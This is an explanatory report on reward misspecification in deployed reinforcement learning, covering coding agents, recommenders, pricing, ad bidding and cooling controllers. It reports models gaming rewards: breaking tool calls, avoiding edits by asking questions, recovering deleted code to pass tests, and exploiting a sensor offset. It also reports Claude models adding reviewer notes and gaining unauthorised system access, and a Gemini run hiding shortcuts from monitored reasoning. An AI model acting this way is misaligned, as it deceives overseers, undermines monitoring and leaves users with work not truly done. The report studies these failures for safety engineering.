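| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

Apart from the faster responses, these gains are close to the one or two percent that Rawat found typical of deployed RL. Jackson and colleagues give no sample size or margin of error. Code that a user keeps is better evidence of quality than a thumbs-up, since it has survived at least some use. But the post does not list all the reward's terms, and if they resemble the first two measures, the A/B test would miss whatever the reward misses, as the test of GPT-4o did.

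### Broken tool calls

Composer acts through *tool calls*, which are structured instructions to do things like read a file or run a terminal command. A call fails if its format is invalid. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls from the training data, so these calls never led to a negative reward. As a result, Composer learned to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

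Cursor has not published the values of its reward, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose that a successful task earns +1 and a failed one −1, and that the model succeeds with probability p. The expected reward for trying is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

A discarded example in effect scores 0. The model therefore does better on average by breaking the call whenever its expected score from attempting the task, 2p − 1, is below 0, which happens when its chance of success, p, is under 50%. More generally, if success scores a and failure scores −b, the threshold is b/(a + b). A harsher penalty for failure makes the problem worse. If a stays at 1 and b rises from 1 to 3, the threshold rises from 50% to 75%.

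A model can learn a habit from examples that its training leaves out. Training makes attempts that end badly less probable, and the probabilities of all possible actions must add up to one, so the broken calls gain some of the probability that the failed attempts lose.

Cursor's remedy was to keep the broken calls in the data as negative examples. If a broken call costs as much as a failure, the comparison changes as follows:

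| Chance of success | Expected reward for trying | Broken call, discarded | Broken call, counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +0.6 | 0 | −1 |
| 30% | −0.4 | 0 | −1 |
| 5% | −0.9 | 0 | −1 |

Trying now beats breaking the call by 2p, so it is better whenever there is any chance of success. But on a nearly hopeless task the advantage is only 0.1 and both options score well below zero, so any other action that still scored 0 would beat them.

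### Questions in place of edits

Asking a clarifying question was one such action. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and a response that only asked a question contained no edit to penalise. With the same invented numbers, if a model has a 40% chance of making a good edit, its expected reward is −0.2 for editing and 0 for asking. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, and its rate of editing fell steeply. Cursor's engineers noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward, after which the rate stabilised.

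This fault was harder to correct than the first. No user wants a broken tool call, but Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, and a large fixed penalty for asking would discourage those questions too.

The simple arithmetic also predicts a milder problem than the one Cursor had, because the model should ask only about tasks with less than a 50% chance of success. Jackson and colleagues write that a quirk in the reward meant "the incentive never reverses", but they do not describe the quirk.

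Scoring each edit against the average edit can produce a continuing decline. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three equally common kinds of task have success rates of 90%, 60% and 30%. The average edit succeeds 60% of the time, so edits on the hardest tasks score below average and the model learns to ask questions there instead. The average success rate of the remaining edits then rises to 75%, which puts the middle group below average, so the model starts asking about those tasks too. In the end it edits only on the easiest tasks, although it is no worse at the others than when it started.

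Such a decline could even look like progress, since in this example the share of edits that succeed rises from 60% to 90% while the model does less and less of the work. Cursor's measure of edits that stay in the codebase would show the same improvement if the company divides by the number of edits made, but Jackson and colleagues do not specify the denominator. The editing rate served as a guardrail metric because it tracked how often the model edited at all, which the share of successful edits does not show.

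Both faults probably qualify as mild incidents. The training data came from live sessions, so some customers presumably received the broken calls and unnecessary questions, though Cursor does not report how many or for how long. Cursor gives better evidence about the cause than OpenAI does in its accounts of flattery and goblins, because Cursor modified the part of the reward it blamed and reports that the behaviour changed in response.

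### When doing nothing should score zero

Cursor's earlier Tab model, which suggests the code a programmer might write next, had an explicit reward under which showing no suggestion was a legitimate choice. According to ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale*, a summary of Cursor's work, Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor trained it to show a suggestion only when the programmer's chance of accepting it is above a target.

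A reward can express that target directly. For example, with invented values of +3 for an accepted suggestion, −1 for a rejected one and 0 for no suggestion, showing a suggestion with probability p of being accepted has an expected reward of 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1. This is positive only when p is above 25%. The threshold formula, b/(a + b), is the same as for broken tool calls, but here the engineers choose the threshold on purpose. ZenML reports that the trained model showed 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted a larger share of them.

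A reward of zero is appropriate when Tab makes no suggestion, because the programmer has not asked for anything and the omission does little harm. But someone who gives Composer a task is still waiting for it to be done. Composer's zero also came from a data-cleaning rule and a gap in the reward, and nobody had decided that a broken call or a question should receive zero.

Acceptance is still a proxy, since a programmer can accept a line and delete it a minute later. Acceptance data is also hard to collect without Cursor's traffic. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how an outside team rebuilt the method in an open-source editor plug-in. The plug-in records an acceptance when the user presses the Tab key, and a rejection after ten seconds or if the user makes another edit. Because the team had too few real users, it had another language model score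 each suggestion from 0 to 10. Training raised the score of a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 4.5 to 6.9, above the 6.5 scored by a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. Because the AI judge replaced users in both training and testing, this result does not show that programmers would prefer the small model's code.

### Do real users make hacking harder?

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training increases the risk of reward hacking but also makes it easier to catch. The risk increases because a model can exploit any step between the user's action and the final reward. Reward hacking is easier to catch because customers who are trying to get work done will object to it, whereas in simulation the model just gets a higher score. The researchers also argue that if the reward captures what users want, a model that raises it is "by definition" a better model.

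That last statement is true but does not support their conclusion. A reward that fully captured what users want would leave nothing to hack, but Cursor's reward did not do so for either of Composer's faults, even though the users were real. Broken tool calls may well have annoyed users, but Cursor's systems discarded those examples before the annoyance could affect the reward. In the case of the questions, engineers found the problem by watching the editing rate. Jackson and colleagues describe each attempted hack as a bug report, but a hack can serve that purpose only if somebody notices it.

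A weaker version of the argument is more convincing. Customers know what they meant by a request, so they can reject code that passes every test and still does the wrong thing. That helps if they notice the fault soon enough and react in a way that the system records. Composer currently gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. A security hole discovered a year later falls outside that window, which makes it a problem of scope in Pan and colleagues' classification. Users may also like the fault, as many liked GPT-4o's flattery.

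Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks, with users returning every few hours or less often. They think feedback will become rarer but clearer, because users will judge a finished result. Longer tasks would also leave more of the agent's work unexamined between judgements.

### Shortcuts in simulated training

Cursor's simulated training has also produced unwanted habits. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the model began to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments at one stage of training, and stopped using any tool except the terminal at another. Engineers watched for new behaviours and added rewards as needed. These supplemented existing rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for specific faults such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished.

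Cursor does not explain the comments, but one term in the reward may have contributed. To make the model quick on easy requests, engineers subtracted a penalty for effort:

C(x) = [(1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1] / [k(1 − q)]

Here x is a weighted mix of the amount of reasoning, the length of messages and the number of tool calls, among other things, and k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 2, for instance, the formula simplifies to x/(1 + x). The first unit of effort adds 0.5 to the penalty and the tenth adds less than 0.01, so extra work raises the penalty a lot on a short task and very little on a long one. If the mix weights a word of private reasoning more heavily than a word written into a file, a model can lower its penalty by reasoning in the file.

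For Composer 2.5, Cursor created 25 times as many artificial tasks as for the previous version. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes one kind, in which an agent deletes a feature from a working codebase and the model in training has to rewrite it, with a reward based on the feature's tests. In one case the model found a leftover cache from a Python type checker, worked out its format and recovered the signature of a deleted function. In another it decompiled Java bytecode, the compiled form of a program, to reconstruct a third-party programming interface.

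Both solutions count as reward hacking because the task was meant to teach the model to write the feature, and the tests could not distinguish newly written code from recovered code. A customer who had lost the original code might still be happy with either solution. Cursor found these cases with AI agents that monitor training, so they are near-misses. Cursor does not report how often they occurred.

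The crudest form of test-gaming is *special-casing*, in which a model writes code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. For example, a function that is supposed to sort any list might contain only the sorted versions of the three lists in the test file, so it would pass the tests but be useless for sorting any other list.

At least one developer has released a coding model with a known tendency to hack its rewards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Claude Sonnet 3.7, a 2025 model, had this tendency and that the company did not detect it until late in training. The post does not report how often the model hacked its rewards. Anthropic's system card for the later Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 includes tests specifically for reward hacking.

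Anthropic caught a more recent case at an earlier stage. In February 2026, it discarded three days of RL on Claude Mythos Preview after the model developed two habits. The model addressed notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. This habit had spread from training tasks that did mention one, much as ChatGPT's mentions of goblins had spread beyond its Nerdy personality. The model also added excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic returned to an earlier checkpoint and changed the training tasks before continuing.

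By that spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. An environment consists of a task, the software the model works in and the rule for scoring the result. In April the company stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems including hackable rewards, broken tasks and misconfiguration. That figure does not measure how often the models cheated. Automated monitors had flagged some of the flawed environments earlier, but human reviewers had dismissed the warnings as false alarms.

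Flawed training may also have contributed to more serious events. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It suspects that hackable training environments were part of the cause, and a later experiment gave this some support. Anthropic then suspended its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already paused some of its own RL. The link to rewards remains a hypothesis, and Anthropic also blames the set-up of the tests, because the models had internet access after being told they had none.

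### Google's misapplied penalty

An accident at Google shows how penalising shortcuts, an obvious response to these incidents, can go wrong. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to this written reasoning as well.

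A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a shortcut earns 1, an honest failure earns 0, and a grader subtracts 2 whenever it detects a shortcut. If the grader detects 90% of the shortcuts that the reasoning mentions and 20% of the others, a shortcut has an expected reward of 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 if the model mentions it and 1 − 0.4 = +0.6 if it doesn't. An unmentioned shortcut therefore has a higher expected reward than an honest failure, while a mentioned one has a lower expected reward. If the grader could not see the reasoning, it would detect 20% in both cases, and mentioning a shortcut would not lower the expected reward.

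*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

These percentages have different bases, so they are easier to compare as counts. If there were 100 hacks at the start, about 11 were silent and the model mentioned the other 89. If the number of hacks grew by the same 26% as the signs of hacking, there were 126 by the end, about 46 of them silent and 80 mentioned. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned hacks fell by only a tenth. A count of suspicious words would have shown a 61% improvement even though the cheating got worse.

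In a similar run where the penalty did not cover the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking, but it does not show that the penalty caused the 26% rise in hacking, which might have happened anyway as the model learned what would pass the tests. The affected run was small and not part of any production model, so the case is a near-miss.

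Dragan and Popa use the episode to illustrate why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Following such a rule takes some engineering. In its own 2026 review, Anthropic found that a fraction of its runs had accidentally trained on the model's reasoning because of several misconfigurations in its training software.

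## Engineering papers: recommenders, notifications, advertising bids and shop prices

Companies also describe their learning systems in engineering papers, usually to announce a successful deployment. The engineers often explain what was wrong with an earlier design, how they fixed it and what a live test found. Most of these faults came up at the design stage or in a limited test, so they are near-misses at most. But the papers give formulas and effect sizes that OpenAI's post-mortems lack. The papers also describe failures that look like bad rewards but have another cause.

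### YouTube's first RL recommender

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that learns to pick candidate videos for YouTube from a catalogue of millions. It uses REINFORCE, a method that makes an action more probable in proportion to the reward that followed it. Chen and colleagues report watch time as the outcome, but they write that the reward reflected "different user activities", with zero for any recommendation the viewer did not click.

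The learner studied logs from older recommenders, which created a problem that had nothing to do with the reward. A video that the old systems showed often had more chances to earn reward, so an uncorrected learner would favour it. In a simulation, the researchers gave ten videos rewards of 1 to 10 and had the old system show the worst video most often (10 times in 55) and the best least often (once in 55). By their formula, an uncorrected learner picks each video with a probability proportional to its reward multiplied by how often the old system showed it. The best video gets only 4.5% of the picks, and two middling ones get 13.6% each. The repair is to multiply each logged example by an *importance weight*,

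π(a|s) / β(a|s)

where π is the probability that the new policy would choose video a for a user in state s, and β is the probability that the old systems did.

In a live test, this correction nearly tripled the share of nominations from outside the most-nominated videos. People watched 0.53% more videos, but total watch time did not change significantly. Chen and colleagues took the result as a sign that viewers were enjoying themselves more.

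The method optimised a single pick, but YouTube shows many videos at once, so the researchers next adjusted it to account for this. They multiplied each update by K(1 − π)^(K−1), where π is the probability that the policy picks the video and K was set to 16. The multiplier is close to 16 for a video the policy almost never picks, about 3.3 for one it picks 10% of the time, and below 0.1 at 30%. Once a video is likely to appear somewhere on the page, the learner stops promoting it and other videos can gain. Watch time rose by 0.85% and the number of videos viewed fell by 0.16%. This time the researchers treated watch time as the measure of success. Both changes may have been improvements, but the paper reports no separate measure of enjoyment that could show how to interpret watch time and views when they move in opposite directions.

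Importance weights can become very large. If the old systems chose a video once in 1,000 times and the new policy would choose it once in 10, a click on it gets a weight of 100. YouTube capped the weights at e³, or about 20. When the engineers raised the cap to e⁵, about 148, watch time fell by 0.52%. They suggest that the learner had overfitted to a few logged choices that happened to earn a high reward.

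That loss was not a reward failure, because both versions in the test used the same reward, as did both versions in every other live experiment in the paper. The experiments are good evidence about how to learn from old logs, but they cannot show whether the reward matched the "long term satisfaction" that Chen and colleagues give as their aim. The researchers say they looked at various metrics, but report no guardrail for the quality or safety of the videos.

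### The value of leaving the page

By 2024, YouTube was ranking candidate videos with a learned system whose main reward was viewer satisfaction. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, which YouTube used first on the page where a video plays and later on the home page and in Shorts. It replaced a hand-designed formula whose weights were tuned by an automated search.

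Earlier methods for ranking a list usually assumed that a user who leaves it without clicking is worth nothing from then on. On YouTube, that user may go to the home page and find something better. Wu and colleagues therefore estimate the *lift* of each video, which is the expected future reward if the user clicks on it minus the expected future reward if the user leaves. They rank videos by

score = [p_click / (p_click + p_leave)] × lift

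where p_click and p_leave are the probabilities that a user who looks at the video will click on it or leave the page. The following numbers are invented.

| Video | p_click / (p_click + p_leave) | Future reward after a click | Score if leaving is worth 0 | Score if leaving is worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 6 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 9 | 4.5 | 2.5 |

Video A gets clicks easily but adds little to what the viewer would have got anyway. It ranks first only if the reward excludes what happens elsewhere on the site.

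Wu and colleagues tested this on live users by setting the value of leaving to zero. Satisfaction from watch-page recommendations rose by 0.2% on their metric, but satisfaction across the whole platform fell by 0.46% (95% confidence interval 0.43% to 0.49%). A team judged only on the watch page would have counted the change as a success. This is a real-world case of what Pan and colleagues call scope misspecification, because the reward covered one page instead of the whole site. The evidence is unusually good because the engineers changed only one term and measured both the narrow and the broad outcome.

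The system in the same paper at first used fixed weights to combine its main objective with secondary ones, which Wu and colleagues do not name. When engineers changed the model's architecture, one secondary objective moved by 13.15%, although nobody had decided to change its importance. This can happen when a new model's predictions for an objective are more spread out. If the spread doubles, the same weight has twice the influence on the ranking.

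YouTube fixed this by specifying the trade-off between objectives instead of the weights. The system now adjusts its weights during training so that the combined score stays sufficiently correlated with each secondary objective, measured on videos it promotes at random. With this fix, the same architecture change moved the secondary objective by only 1.46%. People still have to choose how strong each correlation should be, and YouTube tunes those settings in live experiments.

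### Satisfaction is also a proxy

Few viewers tell a platform whether they are satisfied. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reviews how engineers deal with this shortage. Some predict the missing survey answers from behaviour, and others split satisfaction into smaller rewards that arrive more often. Most methods still depend on behavioural proxies, strong causal assumptions or offline data. A reward labelled "satisfaction" may therefore consist largely of survey answers that a model predicted from clicks and watch time.

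Such predictions can themselves be biased. *Learning to Alleviate Familiarity Bias in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a correction that YouTube launched for several scores that predict satisfaction. It adjusts each score for how familiar the content is to the viewer, based for example on how often and how recently they watched that creator or genre. A ranker that maximised the uncorrected scores would have favoured familiar content. In A/B tests of the correction, a larger share of watch time went to content that was new to the viewer, while total watch time was unchanged or slightly higher. These results indicate little loss of engagement, but they do not measure whether viewers were happier with the new mix.

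Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, directly compared a reward model with real user feedback as sources of reward for its recommender, OneRec. OneRec uses one generative model instead of the usual sequence of retrieval and ranking models, and its first version learned from a reward model's scores. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes that reward model as vulnerable to hacking and presents user feedback as safer because it directly reflects what users prefer, but the live results are less clear-cut.

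| Change in A/B test | Reward model | User feedback | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.269% | +0.299% | +0.283% |
| Likes, main app | +6.552% | +2.435% | +7.010% |
| Likes, Lite version | +7.798% | +4.008% | +6.267% |

All three rewards raised time in the app by about the same amount, but the reward model raised likes much more than user feedback alone did. It may have favored videos that people liked better, or videos that attract likes without being worth more of anyone's time. The test cannot distinguish these explanations. GPT-4o's thumbs-up signal also came from real users, so using real feedback does not rule out reward hacking.

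According to *OxygenREC-v2* (2026), reward models are a weak point in generative recommenders because a ranking model trained on past data scores unfamiliar outputs unreliably, so a policy can raise its score without improving its recommendations. Meta's engineers diagnosed a similar problem in version 12 of their character chatbot. The industrial system that *OxygenREC-v2* uses as its baseline had a reward that combined terms for format, relative order, ranking and diversity. These terms conflicted, and balancing their weights became a separate tuning problem.

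*AgentX* (2026) describes a system that uses the A/B test itself as the reward. AI agents write changes to a recommender's code, run them on live traffic, and keep or roll back each change according to the result. Guardrail metrics can block a change. The designers wanted live results because a change can improve an internal score while harming users' long-term experience. Selecting by A/B result is a form of optimisation, as it was when OpenAI chose among GPT-4o candidates. This system selects that way at every revision, so any harm that the test doesn't measure can build up.

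### Facebook's controller for notification volume

Gauci and colleagues rewarded Facebook's push-notification policy for interactions and activity on the site, and subtracted a penalty for each notification sent. The policy estimates the long-term value of sending a notification and of dropping it, and sends it if the difference exceeds a threshold. As a safeguard outside the reward, a *PID controller* adjusts this threshold to keep the proportion of notifications sent close to that of the previous production system. A PID controller is a standard feedback device that corrects a setting according to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change.

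The controller makes the penalty matter less. In an invented example, three notifications are worth 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 before the penalty, and the old system sent one in three. With a penalty of 0.05 they are worth 0.45, 0.25 and 0.05, and with a penalty of 0.2 they are worth 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1. In both cases the controller moves the threshold until only the first one goes out. If decisions did not affect one another, the size of the penalty would make no difference. In the full RL system, the penalty changes the estimated value of later notifications, so it can still affect which ones go out, but it has little effect on how many.

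Setting the penalty too low will therefore not flood users with notifications. But the policy also keeps the old system's volume, so if Facebook was already sending too many notifications, the learner could not correct this, however well it predicted their effects. LinkedIn's policy was freer to change its volume, which rose when engineers put more weight on visits.

Gauci and colleagues report a significant improvement in activity and meaningful interactions, but give no effect sizes. They also describe a related system for people who manage Facebook pages. Supervised models had made those managers more active, but had always lowered the quality of the notifications, for example their click-through rate. The RL policy improved daily, weekly and monthly metrics without lowering notification quality.

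### Prices on Tmall

Most earlier research on RL for pricing used revenue as the reward. In *Dynamic Pricing on E-commerce Platform with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) instead divided revenue by the number of unique visitors for Tmall, Alibaba's online retail platform. They rejected revenue alone because daily changes in the number of people viewing a product can outweigh the effect of its price.

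Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a product costs 100 on Monday, when 20 of its 1,000 visitors buy it. On Tuesday the price is 80, a promotion elsewhere on the site raises the number of visitors to 2,000, and 44 of them buy. Revenue rises from 2,000 to 3,520, so a learner rewarded for revenue would credit the price cut with a 76% gain. Revenue per visitor falls from 2.00 to 1.76, which correctly shows that the cut lost money.

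The new reward, revenue per visitor, removes noise by ignoring any effect of price on the number of visitors. If the lower price attracted the extra visitors, the cut really did raise revenue by 76%, and the new reward penalises a good decision. This would happen if shoppers compared prices before opening a product page.

Revenue per visitor suited luxury goods, for which it had a correlation of −0.57 with the price level over 90 days. For fast-moving goods such as groceries, the correlation was only 0.15, and Liu and colleagues could not guarantee that training would settle on a stable policy. For these products they rewarded the change in revenue per visitor:

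r_t = x_t − x_(t−τ)

Here x_t is revenue per visitor on day t and τ is the number of days between the two measurements. With τ = 1, rewarding the change in revenue per visitor is nearly equivalent to rewarding its level. Over an unlimited period, with a discount factor γ for later rewards, the discounted sum of the daily changes equals (1 − γ) times the discounted sum of the levels, minus the starting level, so the policy that maximises one sum also maximises the other. Unlike the first replacement, which changed the system's goal, the second makes the reward easier to learn from.

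In an offline test on more than 40,000 products, rewarding the change in revenue per visitor produced better and steadier policies than rewarding revenue per visitor itself. Liu and colleagues did not train a policy on raw revenue for comparison. They claim in the abstract that field results favour the new reward over revenue, but they support this with an analysis of how revenue and revenue per visitor vary with price.

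The field experiments compared RL with human managers, using groups of similar products. The team could not randomise prices among customers because showing people different prices at the same time would have been illegal. In a 15-day markdown season, the learner priced 500 luxury products and was rewarded for profit per visitor. On the paper's rescaled axes, its products averaged 0.16 in profit per visitor, against −0.04 for 2,000 products that managers priced. The managers had raised revenue by selling below cost, which shows that people can also pursue a proxy (revenue) at the expense of the goal (profit).

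For fast-moving goods, revenue per visitor improved about five times as much year on year under RL as under the managers. The reward may not account for the whole difference, because the learner could change its prices daily, while managers usually set theirs at the start of the month and revised only some of them. Comparing two learners with different rewards that changed prices equally often would have been a fairer test of the reward.

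### Advertising bids that compete with each other

A reward that works for one advertiser can work less well when many use it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sponsored Search Real-time Bidding* (Zhao, Qiu and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that bids for places in Alibaba's search results on behalf of advertisers. Each bid is a multiple of the predicted chance that the shopper will buy, and the learner chooses the multiple every hour. The learner's reward is the value of the resulting purchases, with the day's spending held fixed.

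| Live test | Reward | Purchase value per unit of ad spending |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ads with no keywords in common | Each ad's own purchases | +35.04% |
| 1,000 ads | Each ad's own purchases | +6.29% |
| 1,000 ads | Own purchases plus a reward shared by all | +13.01% |

The baseline in each case was Alibaba's usual method of setting a bid for each keyword. Zhao and colleagues suggest that competition among the ads could explain the smaller gain in the larger test. Each learner treats the others' bids as part of the environment, so they may all move their budgets into the same profitable hours and drive up the price.

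In an invented example, two advertisers each have a budget of 100, and 15% of evening clicks and 10% of daytime clicks lead to a purchase. A click costs 1, but an evening click costs 1.25 if both advertisers bid then. If both choose the evening, each gets 80 clicks and 12 purchases, for a total of 24 purchases. If one moves to the daytime, the evening bidder gets 15 purchases and the other gets 10, for a total of 25. Learners rewarded only for their own purchases would both stay in the evening, because either would lose two purchases by moving. A shared reward for total purchases can lead one of them to move.

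The fall from 35% to 6% is weak evidence for this explanation, since the ten ads were a different group and their individual results ranged from −9.79% to +65.19%. The comparison between 6.29% and 13.01% is better evidence because it uses the same 1,000 ads and changes the reward. *Real-Time Bidding with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Display Advertising* (2018), another paper from Alibaba, also found that coordinated bidders got better overall results than purely self-interested ones.

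Whether the selfish reward was misspecified depends on whose goal counts. It matched what each advertiser wanted from its own bidder. The shared reward suits the platform and the average advertiser, but in the example one advertiser makes two fewer sales under it. Zhao and colleagues report only averages for the 1,000 ads, so we don't know how many advertisers lost out. Coordination between competing sellers can also harm customers when the learners set prices instead of bids.

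Later systems gave the learner less control. Korenkevych and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Production Bidding Policies*, trained Meta's bidder on logs from about 200,000 week-long campaigns and used the result to adjust the existing bidding formula. In a week-long A/B test, their performance metric rose by 0.17% (95% confidence interval 0.05% to 0.3%). After launch, they ran the test in reverse, with the old formula as the experimental version, and found that the new system's gain was 0.16%. The second test is valuable because an effect this small would be hard to believe from a single test.

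Zhou, Loh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning for Controller Parameters in the Auto-Bidding System at Pinterest* that advertisers want cheap clicks but also want their budgets spent by the end of a campaign. Cost matters more early on, because unspent money can roll over to the next day, but spending the budget becomes urgent near the deadline. A weighted sum of these goals with fixed weights would therefore be wrong for part of every campaign.

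Their system estimates the effects on spending and on cost per click separately, and combines them only when it makes a decision:

score = Q_spend − β(d) × Q_cost

Here d is the number of days left, and the weight β(d) falls as the deadline approaches. Suppose, with invented weights, that a setting would raise spending by 2% and cost per click by 1%. A weight of 3 early in the campaign gives 2 − 3 = −1, so the system rejects the setting. A weight of 1 near the end gives 2 − 1 = 1, so the system accepts it. Engineers can change the trade-off without retraining the model.

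The learner measures both effects relative to Pinterest's production baseline instead of in dollars, which makes them comparable. It can only choose among nine combinations of small adjustments to an existing PID controller, once a day for each campaign. In this deployment it works as a bandit, and β(d) handles the trade-off between days. Cost per click fell by 0.25% in an A/B test with no loss of revenue, and costs were also lower in measurements over the two months after launch.

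The reward still favours spending the whole budget, which brings Pinterest revenue, even though an advertiser whose clicks rarely lead to sales might be better off keeping some of it.

### Limits of engineering papers

Companies mostly publish successes, so reward faults appear in these papers mainly where they help explain a new method. Wu and colleagues, for example, tested a reward without a term for the value of leaving the page, to show that their formula needed it.

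The tests are also short compared with the outcomes that the authors hope to influence.

| System | Length of live comparison | Main outcome reported |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube candidate videos | Several days per experiment | Watch time |
| YouTube ranking | About a week | Satisfaction metric |
| Alibaba search ads, 1,000-ad test | One day | Purchase value per unit of spending |
| Meta bidder | One week, run twice | Performance metric |
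| Tmall fast-moving goods | 30 days, run twice | Change in revenue per visitor |
| Pinterest bidder | A/B test, then two months of measurements | Cost per click |

A week-long test can detect a small change in viewing, but it is too short to show whether people regret the time they spent or eventually leave. A longer test would help only if it measured the relevant outcomes. Liu and colleagues changed Tmall's prices no more than once a day, partly because frequent changes could damage a product's "price image" and shoppers' trust, but their reported results include no measure of trust. Similarly, none of the outcomes in the table would capture the effects of engagement ranking on users' mood or politics, and most of the evidence on those effects comes from internal documents and outside experiments.

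## Engineering reports: cooling plants, video encoding, chip layout and inventory

Companies also use reinforcement learning to run or design physical and technical systems. They can measure the main aims of these systems in kilowatt-hours, bits or days of stock, whereas they cannot tell from a recommender's logs whether viewers are better off. The published accounts of these engineering systems describe few failures caused by the reward, but they do describe surprises, several of which came from the constraints, the sensors or the training data.

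### Cooling two buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest account. Google, its AI laboratory DeepMind and the equipment maker Trane ran two trials, one at a university and one in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At both sites, chillers cool the water that circulates through the buildings, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors. Every five minutes, the learned controller reads 50 measurements and chooses 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run. Its reward is the negative of the energy the plant uses in those five minutes.

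Switching the plant off would maximise that reward. The engineers therefore kept comfort and safety out of the reward and wrote them as constraints, with 59 limits on the settings and 24 on later measurements. They had considered penalties for breaking a limit, but found it very hard to get anyone to name specific values. With constraints, people only had to specify the limits, without deciding how many kilowatt-hours a degree of warmth was worth.

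The controller can check limits on settings directly, but has to predict whether a setting will break a limit on a later measurement. It uses ten neural networks, trained from different starting points, and treats their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. For an upper limit u, it keeps a setting only if

μ + ασ ≤ u

where μ is the networks' average prediction, σ is the spread of their predictions, and α is 1. Suppose the water must stay at or below 45°F. (The predictions here are invented.) A setting with a predicted maximum of 44.5°F and a spread of 0.2 passes, at 44.7. A setting with a lower prediction of 44.2°F but a spread of 0.9 fails, at 45.1. Among the settings that pass, the controller usually picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use, again adding a margin for uncertainty. In 5% of decisions it explores, and uncertainty then counts in a setting's favour, but it still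 chooses only from those that passed.

Trane's existing rule-based system was the fallback controller. It took over if the learned controller broke a limit by more than the tolerated amount or found no permitted setting, and staff could also switch to it at any time. Only a person could switch back to the learned controller.

The two controllers ran on alternate days for about three months. Luo and colleagues discarded the first two hours after each handover and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and demand for cooling. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. It saved less on hot days with high demand, when the equipment was near capacity and there was little left to optimise.

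The paper reports that occupants were as comfortable as before, but comfort was also measured by a proxy. The evidence is that the plant stayed within its limits about as often as it had under the old controller. The reward counts the energy used by the chiller plant but not by the fans that move air through the buildings. Warmer water can save energy at the chiller but make the fans use more, and the paper does not report energy use for the buildings as a whole.

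### Surprises in the plant room

At first, the networks' predictions did not depend on the settings they were supposed to evaluate. The old controller followed fixed rules, so many settings hardly varied in the historical data. The networks could therefore predict energy use with a low average error from the weather and the demand for cooling, but they could not predict the effect of changing a setting.

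The engineers found the problem by altering one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling experts expected. For example, running two chillers when demand is low should use more energy than running one. They then cut the inputs from 176 available measurements to 50 and gave different groups of predictions their own inputs. They also trained only on data collected while the learned controller was running, although the old controller had produced roughly ten times as much. The engineers accepted that some of these changes increased the average prediction error. Prediction error had been a poor proxy for a model's usefulness in control, although the reward itself was not at fault.

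The constraints caused a different problem, because they are also a specification that people can get wrong. The controller considered up to 100,000 combinations of settings at each step, and sometimes the limits ruled out all of them. Building managers had never had to write down their requirements so precisely, and some of the limits conflicted. The engineers also noticed the old controller taking useful actions that the new one's limits prohibited. They worked with Trane to relax the limits in both cases. The fallback controller made it safe to discover these mistakes.

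The third surprise looks more like reward hacking. The supply water had an upper limit of 45°F, measured by a master sensor, but the learned controller set a chiller to 47°F. The chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the master sensor, so the master sensor still read 45°F. Luo and colleagues present this as a useful correction for poor calibration, which it was if the chiller's sensor was wrong. If the master sensor had been reading 2°F too low, the same behaviour would have sent out water above the limit without the system recording a violation. Constraints apply to measurements, so an optimiser can exploit a faulty sensor in a constraint as it can in a reward.

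### Google's data centres

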